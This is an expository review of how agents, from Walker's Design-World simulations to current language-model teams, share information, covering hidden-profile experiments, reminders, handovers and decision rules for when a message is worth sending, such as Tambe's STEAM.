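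Receivers can also fail when they have all the evidence. A compressed manual of 1,024 entries fits into 256 tokens, but the larger Qwen model read it correctly in only 22 of 25 cases. With eight times as much room to reason, it got all 25 right from identical messages. The smaller Qwen model failed differently in the lookup task, because the agent that knew the code sometimes sent an empty message. These empty messages accounted for all 18 of the model's errors in the two formats where agents took turns. In 17 of those errors, the final agent answered with complete certainty although it had never learned which code to look up.

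### Teams compared with an agent that sees everything

Real tasks usually make all three demands at once. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, compared teams whose members each see part of a problem with a single agent that sees all of it. Their benchmark has 180 tasks, 60 of each kind:

- *Numerical menus.* Two agents choose dishes for two guests. Each knows the stock of about half the ingredients and how one guest rates every dish.
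- *Menus described in words.* Each agent reads part of a description of both guests, covering things like allergies and favourite cuisines, and has to work out what they would enjoy.
- *Dividing up work.* Three agents assign ten tasks among themselves. Each knows its own resources and part of the shared ones, and a leader makes the final decision.

The teams talk for at most six rounds, while the single agent gets one attempt. The score is the percentage of the best achievable result, or zero if the plan breaks a constraint. The table gives the team's score first and the single agent's second. Both scores are from runs without mathematical tools.

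| Model | Numerical menus | Menus in words | Dividing up work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.6 / 96.7 | 56.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 91.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.4 / 97.4 | 78.5 / 92.5 | 53.5 / 79.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.6 / 95.7 | 65.0 / 75.6 | 60.1 / 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.1 / 94.6 | 28.2 / 84.6 | 49.7 / 40.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 34.6 / 90.0 | 38.3 / 78.1 | 53.1 / 76.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.8 / 10.9 | 9.8 / 18.1 | 6.0 / 1.1 |
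| Qwen3-30B | 28.6 / 91.5 | 30.1 / 81.3 | 55.2 / 57.0 |

All seven models date from 2025, and Wang and colleagues switched off their internal reasoning, so the scores don't show the best these models could do.

Most of the loss on menus came from invalid plans. GPT-5.1 pairs produced a valid menu from the descriptions in only 60% of cases, but those menus averaged about 93, slightly above the single agent's score. GPT-4.1-mini pairs produced a valid numerical menu in 13% of cases, and those averaged about 91. The valid cases may have been the easier ones, but the pairs seem to have had more trouble working out which menus were possible than choosing a good one among them. On numerical menus, GPT-4.1-mini overestimated the stock of 56% of ingredients, and GPT-5.1 did so for 36%. These overestimates explain only about 13% of the variation in the gap between teams and single agents.

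The team beat the single agent in a few cases. Without tools, GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini teams had advantages in dividing up work that were small compared with the statistical uncertainty. The differences were clearer when Wang and colleagues gave the agents a solver and a calculator. GPT-4.1-mini teams then scored 68.0 against 44.8 for the single agent, and Qwen3-30B teams scored 60.0 against 36.2.

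One failed plan suggests why. The single agent calculated that three kitchen tasks would take a worker seven units of time and that the worker had only six. It noted that this was not allowed, then assigned that worker all three tasks anyway. In the team version, each agent checked proposals against its own limits and rejected those that exceeded them.

To separate the effect of discussion from that of missing information, Wang and colleagues also let teams discuss the work after giving every member all the facts. These are the scores for dividing up work without tools:

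| Model | Separate facts, discussion | All facts, one agent | All facts, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

Splitting up the facts lowered every model's score, by amounts ranging from 5 points for GPT-4.1-mini to 34 for DeepSeek-V3.2. With the facts held constant, discussion helped every model. A team beats the single agent when the errors its members catch outweigh the information they lose. But the teams had several rounds to correct a plan and the single agent had only one, so a single agent with time to check its own work might have gained as much.

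Some agents also received the information they needed but didn't use it. When GPT-5.1 teams had the solver, its last solution for dividing up the work averaged 96.7, but the agents never adopted it unchanged and scored 76.1.

### Newer models and real documents

Park, Jeong and colleagues found the same kind of gap in *TeamGym* (late 2026). They built problems from contracts, company filings, medical papers and program code. For each problem, they identified a set of facts that were each necessary and together sufficient to settle the answer. They then tested eight models in three conditions: one agent received all the facts, several agents received one fact each, or the agents received documents and had to find the facts themselves. For example, in a tax problem, an agent might be told that George received $5,012, or might get a longer text that mentions the payment.

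Distributing the facts among the agents lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points, and making the agents find them in documents lowered it by another 19.9. The team as a whole still had every fact after the first change, so the first drop combines cases where nobody passed on a fact with cases where the deciding agent misused one.

Park and colleagues traced part of the loss to the questions agents asked. In some finance problems, one agent held all the key facts except one. When a coordinator asked that agent something specific, it often got only part of what the agent knew. Using a coordinator was 31.4 points worse than letting agents speak in turn, compared with 17.8 points worse when each agent held one fact. The extra disadvantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the question with "It is your turn to contribute." Asking first helped in the lookup task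 because the agent knew which entry it needed. A coordinator that doesn't know what its partner has seen can easily ask too narrow a question.

Current flagship models still have trouble working with others. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) covers 25,960 runs in which models worked with language-model partners. Gemini 4 Argon came first with a score of 76.6, or 82.2 at a higher reasoning setting. The paper attributes the models' failures to weak collaboration, not simply to an inability to solve the tasks.

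### Hidden profiles

The clearest evidence on pooling facts comes from hidden-profile experiments, which the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. In these experiments, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by combining what its members know privately. At the start, nobody knows which of their facts the others lack.

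*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels ready, that East Town, beyond a tunnel, offers shelter, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fire has stopped the truck. Together these four facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. None of them is decisive alone, so an agent might reasonably think its own fact isn't worth mentioning.

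People find such problems hard too. According to *Consilience* (2026), a 2012 meta-analysis found that groups talked much more about facts they all knew than about private ones, and chose the right option less often than groups whose members had every fact. On three of Li and colleagues' tasks, people chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start. GPT-4.1 agents scored 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3% on the same tasks.

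Li and colleagues then extended the test to 65 tasks and 15 models, mostly from 2025. Teams averaged 30.1%, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. The best team, using Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1%. More conversation didn't solve the problem, as GPT-4.1 teams did best with 15 rounds and worse with 20.

### Failing to share and failing to reason

A wrong team decision doesn't reveal whether the agents withheld the facts or misjudged them. Li and colleagues changed how the agents communicated in 18 of the tasks to find out:

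| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts and objections, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent first states everything it knows | 92.6% | 98.2% |

When the agents had all the facts, they nearly always reached the right answer, so they could reason well enough. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents fail to bring the facts out. But full disclosure gives the agents every fact before anyone has argued for an option, so the test can't distinguish agents that never mention a fact from agents that agree on an answer before the fact comes up. The exchange procedure addresses both problems. Each agent contributes one or two facts and a reason why the favoured option might be wrong, without knowing which facts the others lack.

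Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, looked at what agents said in these tasks. In discussions between DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agents, only 1.7% of private facts appeared in full in any message, and the groups voted correctly 24.6% of the time. A separate call to the same model was right 25.6% of the time after reading the whole discussion, 35.9% with no notes, and 89.7% when given every fact. The model could not have recovered the missing facts by reading the discussion better, because they were not in it.

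Siboni, Springer and Rostami (2026), in *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning*, found the opposite problem in groups of 16 agents, which mentioned most of their private facts but chose correctly in only 6–16% of runs across seven open models. The researchers then had a program pick out the original facts that agents had mentioned and forward each one to the agents that lacked it, without the senders' arguments or answers. Accuracy rose to 76–89%. It also rose by 63 percentage points with GPT-6 Luna and 59 with Claude Haiku 5.5, two recent commercial models tested with internal reasoning switched off.

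Part of this improvement came from no longer repeating facts that everyone knew. But when Siboni and colleagues added the senders' reasoning and answers to the same forwarded facts, the senders' conclusions misled the receiving agents, and accuracy fell from 88% to 44% for one model and from 88% to 54% for another.

The two studies' results differ partly because of their instructions and measurements. Imel and colleagues told agents to write one or two sentences and counted a fact only if it appeared in full. Siboni and colleagues allowed 100 words and counted a fact as mentioned if the message repeated enough of its unusual words. An agent with room for one sentence tends to use it for its recommendation, so the first thing to check in a failing team is whether the length limit leaves room for evidence.

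Telling agents to send what is relevant doesn't fully solve the selection problem either. Imel and colleagues describe a hospital choosing a scanner supplier on price, safety and speed of repairs. One supplier has passed every safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. Both facts are relevant, and passing on only the first would favour the wrong supplier even though it is true. In the usual hidden-profile arrangement, short summaries that kept the facts relevant to the criteria were 23 to 31 points less accurate on two small open models than summaries that kept the rarest facts, even with perfect judgement of relevance. Keeping the rarest facts isn't a safer general rule, because it failed badly when the private facts were the misleading ones. The summary has to preserve the balance of evidence between the options.

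Even a complete list of facts can mislead a reader if it is presented badly. In the same arrangement, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose correctly 72.8% of the time when each fact was labelled with the names of the agents that had stated it, and 97.2% of the time when Imel and colleagues removed the names. The model gave extra weight to facts with many names, although the researchers had given those facts to every agent. The number of names would have been real evidence if several agents had observed the same thing independently.

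Park and colleagues isolated the final decision in a similar way, by keeping the agents' messages fixed and changing only which ones the deciding agent read. In one set of tax problems, some agents had received documents that contained none of the key facts. The deciding agent succeeded 21.2% of the time when it read these agents' messages and 68.9% of the time when it didn't, although it had the same key evidence in both cases. It clearly failed to disregard the extra messages, but the test doesn't show whether their length or their content did the harm.

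## How much to say in a proposal

When Bill proposes putting his green couch in the study, Kim already knows what the couch is worth and that a matching green chair will be in the same room. Bill still has to decide whether to remind her of either fact.

### The rule against repetition

The usual advice is to leave such things out. The philosopher Paul Grice put it as a maxim that speakers should not give more information than the conversation requires, and designers of dialogue programs built similar rules into their planners. Walker argues that the rule depends on four assumptions:

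1. *Unlimited working memory.* Everything the hearer knows is available for reasoning at every moment.
2. *Perfect inference.* The hearer draws every conclusion that follows from what she knows.
3. *Messages as the only cost.* Remembering and reasoning take no effort worth saving.
4. *Automatic acceptance.* The hearer believes whatever the speaker asserts and adopts whatever he proposes.

If all four held, Bill would only ever need to say "Let's put the green couch in the study." Yet redundant utterances, which break the rule, make up about 12% of Walker's radio dialogues. Some show that a listener has accepted what she heard, which would be pointless if acceptance were automatic. Others state a conclusion that the listener could have worked out. One host explained that certain retirement accounts had been open only to people without a company pension, and the caller replied that the company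 did have one. The host then said, "Then you're not eligible for eighty one," meaning the tax year 1981.

Speakers also repeat reasons their listeners already know. In an example of Walker's, somebody walking to work suggests taking Walnut Street and adds "It's shorter," to a companion who knows the route. *Discourse and Deliberation* (Walker, 1994) explains that the companion doesn't need the reason if she goes along with every suggestion, or if she can't think of another route, because Walnut Street is then the best option she has. The reason matters when she has an alternative in mind and can't immediately recall how the two compare.

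### Reasoning from what is in mind

Walker's explanation for the repetition is that people draw inferences only from facts that are salient. She writes this as two rules, in which A is the speaker, B is the hearer, and P and Q are statements:

```
Say(A, B, P) → Salient(B, P)

Salient(B, P) ∧ BEL(B, P) ∧ Salient(B, P → Q) ∧ BEL(B, P → Q)
    → BEL(B, Q)
```

Under the first rule, whatever A says to B becomes salient for B. Under the second, B concludes Q if she believes both P and "P implies Q" and both are salient for her. A standard logic of belief would leave out these two salience conditions. With them, Kim can know about the green chair and know what makes a matched pair without noticing that the green couch would complete one. Inferences also become harder as they require more facts to be salient at once.

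One radio host seems to have allowed for this. He learned that a caller had all her money in six-month certificates and advised her to spread it around. They then discussed her retirement for 14 utterances. When he came back to the certificates, he repeated his advice and the fact that they were all for six months before saying that he didn't like "putting all my eggs in one basket." The caller needed both to see how the proverb applied to her.

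Walker tested the idea on the corpus by comparing 32 utterances that stated an inference with 82 paraphrases. She treated a fact as salient if it had come up in the last two turns. The facts behind the utterance were salient for 24 of the inferences (75%) and 43 of the paraphrases (52%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This support is indirect because it shows when people state inferences, not when they fail to draw them. A speaker may state a conclusion soon after its premises because that is when it is relevant.

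### Four strategies

Walker's simulated agents can follow one of four strategies. Three concern the proposal, and the fourth concerns what an agent says after both agents have agreed.

| Strategy | Example | What it does for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Say the minimum | "Let's put the green rug in the study." | Nothing, since the partner has to recall everything else |
| Add the warrant | "The green rug is worth 56. Let's put it in the study." | Brings the rug's value to mind |
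| Restate a premise | "We agreed on the purple couch for the study. Let's put the purple rug in the living room." | Brings to mind one half of a possible matched pair |
| Close with the consequence | "So we've agreed on the green rug, and we no longer have it." | Reinforces the fact that the rug is no longer available |

An agent that restates a premise still leaves its partner to infer that the couch and the rug match. An agent that closes with the consequence states a conclusion its partner has already drawn. Design-World agents always work out that a rug they have placed is no longer in stock, so the closing can only help them remember it. Only one of the two agents used this strategy in the experiments, because once one agent has closed a discussion, the other has nothing to close. In *Design-World*, Walker and Jordan mention a different kind of closing, in which the agent announces the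 score so far.

### The price of a reason

To compare the strategies, Walker subtracts the agents' effort from the quality of their plan:

```
performance = quality of solution − collaborative effort

collaborative effort = (cost per message   × number of messages)
                     + (cost per inference × number of inferences)
                     + (cost per retrieval × number of retrievals)
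```

The counts cover both agents over the whole dialogue because, as the psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues proposed, people in conversation try to keep their joint effort low. A speaker may therefore do extra work if it saves the listener even more. Walker measures retrievals by the number of memory locations an agent searches, and expresses all effort in the same points as the furniture.

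Suppose a team loses 1 point for each message and 0.01 points for each retrieval. If Bill adds the rug's value to his proposal as a warrant, he sends one extra message. If the plan and the number of inferences stay the same, the warrant must save at least 100 retrievals (1 ÷ 0.01) to make up for the lost point.

Whether it can save that many depends on how far Kim would otherwise search. Her memory has 63 locations within three steps of the pointer, so with a search radius of 3, even a complete search costs only 0.63 points, less than the message that would replace it. With a radius of 4, a complete search covers 129 locations and costs 1.29 points. With a radius of 7, it covers 575 and costs 5.75. Kim may find the value before she has searched everywhere, or search more than once for the same proposal, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they show why a reminder saves little effort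 for an agent that would soon have given up looking. (Walker's 1994 paper describes a retrieval in this setting as costing a tenth as much as a message, but the costs she used make it a hundredth. At a tenth, the warrant would have to save only 10 retrievals.)

Deciding what to say also takes computation. *MASBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of language models, compared agents that used a gate to decide when and where to send messages with agents that routed them at random. The gate reduced the number of tokens sent with every model tested. However, the total number of tokens generated during the messaging phase rose with GPT-5-nano, because the decisions used tokens, and rose slightly with DeepSeek-v3.2.

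### Five versions of the furniture task

Walker's main experiments compare each strategy with saying the minimum. She ran 200 dialogues for each strategy at each of three memory levels, so each comparison covers 1,200 dialogues. She needed many runs because chance affects what the agents recall. Agents with low memory had a search radius of 3 or 4, those with middle memory 6 or 7, and those with high memory 11 or 16. Walker expected human memory to fall in the middle range, because a radius of 7 had reproduced human performance in an experiment on remembering lists of words.

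She also varied what the agents had to achieve:

| Task | How the plan scores |
|---|---|
| Simple | Each valid item earns its value, and mistakes earn nothing |
| Matching reasons | The plan scores zero if the agents disagree about the reasons for its steps |
| Pairs in one room | Only matched pairs that both agents have noticed count, with a 50-point bonus for each |
| Pairs across rooms | The same, but the two items must be in different rooms |
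| No errors | One invalid step reduces the whole plan to zero |

An agent that accepts an item without recalling its value records no reason for accepting it, so the agents can disagree about reasons even though they start with the same values. Walker included this task because agents that share their reasons are more likely to change their plans compatibly when circumstances change. The no-errors task is like building a tower, where a missing foundation block ruins everything above it.

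The results table lists costs in the order message, inference, retrieval. A dash means Walker's test showed no significant difference from saying the minimum.

| Strategy | Task | Costs | Low memory | Middle memory | High memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the warrant | Simple | 0, 0, 0 | – | – | – |
| Add the warrant | Simple | 1, 1, 0.01 | – | better | – |
| Add the warrant | Simple | 10, 0, 0 | worse | – | worse |
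| Add the warrant | Matching reasons | 0, 0, 0 | better | better | better |
| Add the warrant | Matching reasons | 10, 0, 0 | better | better | worse |
| Restate a premise | Pairs in one room | 0, 0, 0 | better | – | – |
| Restate a premise | Pairs across rooms | 0, 0, 0 | better | better | better |
| Restate a premise | Pairs across rooms | 10, 0, 0 | better | better | better |
| Close with the consequence | Simple | 0, 0, 0 | worse | – | better |
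| Close with the consequence | No errors | 0, 0, 0 | – | better | better |

Walker twice claims a benefit, in her captions or summary, that her tests don't establish. Significance at the 5% level required a test value of 3.88. The value was 2.07 for warrants at high memory when retrieval has a cost, and 3.64 for closings at low memory in the no-errors task.

### When a warrant is worth it

Walker predicted that warrants would help agents with low memory even in the simple task, by letting them compare options better. But warrants made no significant difference when all processing carried no penalty. When retrieval was penalized, warrants helped agents with middle memory, which no longer had to search for the options' values.

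When messages carried a 10-point penalty and nothing else was penalized, a warrant could make up for its penalty only by leading to a better plan or fewer later messages. In the simple task, agents with low or high memory did worse with warrants. Walker doesn't explain why agents with middle memory didn't. Perhaps warrants prevented some of their disagreements, which would have saved messages because an agent that rejects a counter-proposal has to send a reason as well as the rejection.

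With the same 10-point penalty per message, warrants still helped agents with low or middle memory when their reasons had to match. In that case, forgetting a value can lose the team its whole plan, which may be worth more than 400 points, so a reminder is worth losing 10 points. Agents with high memory usually recall the values anyway. Warrants helped them slightly when messages had no penalty, but not enough to justify losing 10 points each time.

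Walker's earlier experiments, with 100 dialogues at each setting, mostly agree with this. In the simple task with a retrieval cost of 0.01, Walker found that warrants helped at every radius tested from 3 to 16, including the high-memory range where the later test was inconclusive. Even with a retrieval cost of 0.0001, she found a benefit at radii of 11 and 16. When messages cost 10, she reported harm only at radii from 1 to 5. The earlier tests compared the whole spread of scores and the later ones compared averages, so they could give different results on the same data. The effect of warrants on agents with high memory in the simple task is therefore unsettled. The benefit to agents with limited memory when reasons must match is much better supported, because it appears in both sets of experiments, whether message costs were low or high.

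### Two agents, two different matches

To notice a matched pair, Kim must have in mind where both items are going and that they are the same colour. If both are for the same room, the agents have probably agreed on the first item recently, so only agents with low memory gained from a reminder. If they are for different rooms, the first agreement may be many messages old, because the agents finish one room before starting the next. Restating the agreement in that case helped at every level of memory, even with a penalty of 10 points per message. Two matching items worth 40 points each score 130 with the bonus, but nothing if either agent misses the match.

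Walker had not expected agents with high memory to benefit, since they could recall the first item without help. She attributes the benefit to their recalling too many possible matches. Suppose the study already contains a purple couch and a purple lamp, and Bill proposes a purple rug for the living room. He is thinking of the couch, but Kim matches the rug with the lamp. Both inferences are valid, but the task rewards only pairs that both agents have noticed. If Bill mentions the couch first, Kim knows which match he means.

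Walker suggests that people's limited working memory may also have this advantage, because two people who can hold only a few recent facts in mind are more likely to reason from the same ones. This explanation fits the final scores her experiment measures, but counting how often the agents drew different conclusions would be a better test.

### Extra words can push out useful ones

In the simple task, closing with the consequence made agents with low memory worse off even when processing carried no penalty, so the plans themselves must have been worse. Walker's explanation is that the closings displace older facts that the agents could otherwise recall. An agent that has just heard twice about the green rug may no longer be able to recall its own red chair, and so can't propose it. Agents with little memory benefit more from being able to think of something to propose than from avoiding an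 occasional mistake.

She gives the same explanation for why warrants did not help these agents in the simple task. The evidence there is weaker, because a finding of no difference would also occur if warrants had little effect of any kind.

Agents with high memory benefited from the closings for a different reason. After Bill has used the green rug, his memory still contains the older belief that he has it, perhaps in several copies. If he can search all of his memory, he finds every copy, and together they can outweigh the single newer record that the rug is gone, so he proposes the rug again. Hearing that it is gone adds another copy of the new fact. Walker compares the mistake to her own habit of believing there are eggs in the refrigerator when she used them the night before. The finding depends on how her agents settle conflicting beliefs, and an agent that always trusted its newest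 record would not need the reminder.

Closings are more valuable when a single mistake ruins the plan, and in the no-errors task they helped agents with middle as well as high memory. In earlier runs, with costs of 1, 1 and 0.01, closings also helped at radii of 3 to 6, so agents with low memory may gain a little too. In the same series, Walker found that closings did harm at some low-memory settings when the agents' reasons had to match, because they pushed the values the agents needed to agree on out of memory. Warrants, by contrast, were highly effective when reasons had to match but less effective in the no-errors task. They did harm there at radii of 1 and 2, because knowing what a rug is worth doesn't help an agent remember that the rug has been used.

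Repetition can make up for limited inference as well as limited memory. In *Informational Redundancy and Resource Bounds in Dialogue*, Walker (1993) limited agents' ability to draw inferences and found that redundant messages could raise their performance to the level of agents that draw every inference.

### What the simulations leave open

Walker regards the results for matched pairs as strong support for her claim that people reason only from salient facts. But she built that limit into the agents, so the experiments can't show that people, or other programs, have it. They do show what follows from the limit, including consequences she hadn't foreseen, such as the benefit to agents with high memory.

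The strategies are also fixed. An agent that adds warrants adds one to every proposal, even if its partner has just heard the same value, and an agent that says the minimum never adds one. The comparisons therefore show which strategy is better on average, but an agent that added a warrant only when its partner needed one might do better than either.

Both agents in each dialogue had the same amount of memory. Walker also tried a strategy in which agents told each other all the options they knew before planning each room. This didn't help, because the lists pushed other useful facts out of memory. Her pilot studies suggest that it can help if one partner has much more memory, since the agent with less memory can pass on what it knows before forgetting it.

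Finally, Kim always knows why Bill has mentioned a value, whereas people have to work out what a remark is for, which limits how much a speaker can leave out. Stone, in *Economy in embodied utterances*, imagines someone whose spouse has asked for goat cheese to make a frittata, and who suspects the household is short of eggs. If the shopper asks "Do you need me to get eggs as well?", the spouse may say no, presumably thinking there are enough. If the shopper mentions only that a couple of eggs went into some bread dough, the spouse has to work out the problem and may get eggs in some less convenient way. Stone concludes that the shortest reliable message may have to include both the offer and the reason. Including the reason doesn't break the rule against repetition, because the spouse didn't know it, but the example shows that a proposal can be too short even for a partner with a perfect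 memory.

### Reminding language models

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tests whether reminders help a language model, even though the model can already read everything in its context, the text it receives as input. The model gets the details of a task over several turns instead of all at once, and a simulated user repeats them in one of two ways. In the "recap" test, the user adds one last message that restates everything they have said. In the "snowball" test, each of the user's messages begins by restating the earlier ones.

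*ERGO* (2025) gives average scores for two OpenAI models over five kinds of task:

| Model | All at once | In pieces | In pieces, snowball | In pieces, recap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 51.4 | 57.4 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8 | 44.3 | 54.0 | 57.7 |

For GPT-4o, the recap recovered just over half of the 27.8 points lost by giving the details in pieces, and the snowball recovered about a fifth. The reminders contained no new information, so these models must have been failing to use details they already had. They resemble Walker's agents in this respect. These are old models, though, and current ones may need less help. A recap is also hard to use in practice, because the user has to know which message will be the last.

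The models' own earlier replies may explain part of the remaining loss. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that removing these replies from the context partly restored performance on maths problems given in pieces. In some cases, a model had invented a detail early on and kept relying on it. Here the extra words did harm by misleading the model, whereas in Design-World they made other facts inaccessible.

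How much a reminder helps also depends on how the model uses it. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that search for documents before answering. Restating earlier turns could recover most or all of the loss, but only if the restated message worked well as a search query.

Long-running agents can lose information outright, because their systems delete or summarise old messages to save space. In *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (2026), when an agent had 20 meetings to arrange at once, the most it was given, and its system dropped the oldest messages first, 97% of its proposals were for times that somebody had already rejected. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) measured how well summarising systems keep side constraints, the extra conditions that users attach to a request. In records of real coding sessions, no system kept more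 than 28.6% of them. A constraint was more likely to survive if the user had repeated it or stated it near the end. Repeated and recent facts are also more likely to be remembered in Walker's memory model, so repeating a fact can be worthwhile when a partner is about to summarise what it has read.

### Handing over work between agents

The tests with recaps involve one model and a simulated user. The closest counterpart between two agents is a handover, in which one takes over the other's unfinished work. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted coding agents at 181 points in 75 tasks. The successor received either the files alone or the files with an account of the earlier work (a full record, a summary or structured notes). With an account, successors took 20–59% fewer steps at the median and read 42–63% fewer tokens in total. The effect on how many tasks they solved was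 smaller and varied between models. Similarly, warrants in the simple task reduced how much agents with middle memory searched but did not significantly improve their plans.

In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), Ganz, Nacson and colleagues studied unequal partners, a case Walker left for later. They had a stronger coding model take over from a weaker one, and the reverse. The stronger model did better when it inherited less of the weaker model's record, while the weaker model did worse without the stronger one's record. So how much to pass on depends on how good the sender's work is. This factor is absent from Design-World, where every reason an agent gives about an item's value is true.

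How much to say also depends on what the partner can already infer. *What Should Agents Say?* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) compared five ways of passing on an agent's output, from the full text to the conclusion alone, using three sizes of the Qwen3 model in two settings. Sending only the conclusion did fairly well when four agents with fixed roles worked in sequence, because each agent knew from its role what to do with it. It did much worse when two agents each had half of the evidence. Sending the full text used a lot of tokens and rarely gave the best results.

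Some of the agents that shared evidence sent only their results, such as a fact they had found, without any surrounding text. They often gave the most accurate answers but used about three times as many tokens as agents using the other methods, because their conversations lasted longer. Huang and colleagues think the missing text had included the cues agents use to recognise that they are finished. An explicit closing like the ones in Design-World might have saved more tokens than it used.

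### Saying how strongly, and to whom

A bare proposal also doesn't show how strongly the sender favours it. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* illustrates this with two agents, Alice and Bob, who must choose between two actions. Suppose Alice's first fact gives action 1 a 70% chance of being the right choice, and Bob's fact lowers this to 55%. Alice has a second fact whose meaning depends on Bob's. Combined with his, it lowers the chance to 45%, so they should choose action 2.

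If Alice and Bob exchange only proposals, Alice proposes action 1 and Bob, who puts the probability at 55%, proposes the same. He would also have proposed it if his fact had raised the probability to 85%, so Alice learns nothing from his answer and they choose wrongly. If Bob says "55%" instead, Alice can work out what he saw and correct the choice. In this version of the problem, agents that exchange only proposals choose wrongly a quarter of the time, however well they reason.

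Stating a probability with a proposal helps only if the partner can rely on the number. When the researchers had language models solve mazes together, the models' stated probabilities were biased, so they were often no more useful than bare proposals. Correcting the probabilities using earlier results consistently improved the teams' decisions.

An agent that leaves out what its partner already knows also has to judge correctly what the partner knows. Language models often get this wrong. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined 480 replies from eight models to a simulated person who had given them research or business work. Another model, which had seen only what that person had seen, checked whether it could understand each reply and whether the reply answered the request. It judged 54% of the replies unusable, from 30% for GPT-5.6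 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the unusable replies referred to things the person had never seen, such as a paper labelled "R07" in the agent's own index. The problem was worse after long stretches of independent work, when the agent had the most to report.

The checking model agreed with the majority of five human readers on 82% of a separate set of replies, so the exact rates are uncertain. Jiang and colleagues also tried to lower the failure rate. Telling the agent about its reader did not help. Giving it explicit requirements for the reply lowered the rate from 52% to 43%, and having a second model rewrite the reply to the same requirements lowered it to 36%.

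## When a message is worth sending

Walker's agents follow fixed strategies. An agent could instead decide case by case, by estimating what each message would achieve.

The value of a message is the team's expected reward if the agent sends it, minus the expected reward if the agent stays silent. The cost of sending is left out of both figures, so that the agent can compare it with the difference:

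```
value of m = E[team reward | send m] − E[team reward | stay silent]

send m if the value of m is greater than the cost of m
```

Suppose Bill and Kim have agreed on the green rug, and Bill then finds that moths have eaten it. There is a 0.3 chance that Kim will buy something to match the rug before she finds out, which would lose the team 20 points. Sending a message takes 4 points off the team's score. If the message is sure to reach Kim and she believes it, it prevents an expected loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6 points, so Bill should send it, for an expected net gain of 2 points.

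If there were a 50% chance that Kim would see the rug for herself before buying anything, the chance of a mistake would fall to 0.15 and the value of the message to 3 points, so Bill should keep quiet. The message is worth sending only if the chance of a mistake is above 0.2 (4 ÷ 20). An unreliable channel also lowers the message's value. If a quarter of messages got lost, the original message would be worth 4.5 points, barely enough to justify sending it.

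A message's value depends on what Kim would do without it. Even surprising news is worth nothing if it wouldn't change her actions, but a fact she already knows can be worth repeating if she would otherwise overlook it. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee applied the same reasoning to self-interested agents, which choose the message with the highest expected benefit to themselves. Bill and Kim share one reward, so what benefits the team benefits each of them.

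### STEAM

Under the theory of joint persistent goals, Bill has to make it mutually believed that the rug is unusable, but the theory doesn't weigh the drawbacks of communicating. In *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), Tambe combined the theory with a rule that weighs them. He was building simulated helicopter pilots for military training exercises. His first version relied on coordination plans written for particular situations, and it kept failing in situations nobody had planned for. One commander finished an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. Another time, a pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle but told nobody, so the company planned a detour around it.

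Agents with joint intentions avoid these failures because they are committed to telling each other when a shared task is over. But the pilots started and ended shared tasks constantly, and announcing every change took up a lot of communication and could be risky near an enemy. Tambe's program, STEAM (a Shell for TEAMwork), therefore has an agent announce the end of a task only if:

```
τ × Cmt > Cc
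```

Here τ is the probability that the teammates don't already know, Cmt is the penalty if some of them stop and others carry on, and Cc is the cost of the message. If B is the reward for ending the task properly, the team expects B − Cc if the agent speaks and B − τ × Cmt if it doesn't. B cancels out, so speaking is better when τ × Cmt is more than Cc. Bill's first case satisfies this rule, since 0.3 × 20 is more than 4.

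Pilots flying in clear weather don't announce that they have reached a waypoint, because their teammates can probably see this and little harm follows if they can't. They do announce enemy tanks, because although their teammates have probably seen those too, the harm is much greater if they haven't.

A similar rule covers the start of a task. If γ × Cme > Cc, the agent checks before starting that its teammates are committed. Here γ is the chance that they aren't, and Cme is the penalty for starting without them. The agent estimates γ partly from what it has just done. If the same team has just finished a task and only one task can follow, γ is low. If the agent picked the next task at random from several equally good ones, γ is high, because its teammates may have picked differently.

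Sometimes an agent isn't sure that a task has to end. A tank on the route may or may not threaten the mission, and a false alarm would make the team abandon a good plan. If δ is the probability that the threat is real and Cn is the cost of a false alarm, the rule becomes:

```
δ × τ × Cmt > Cc + (1 − δ) × Cn
```

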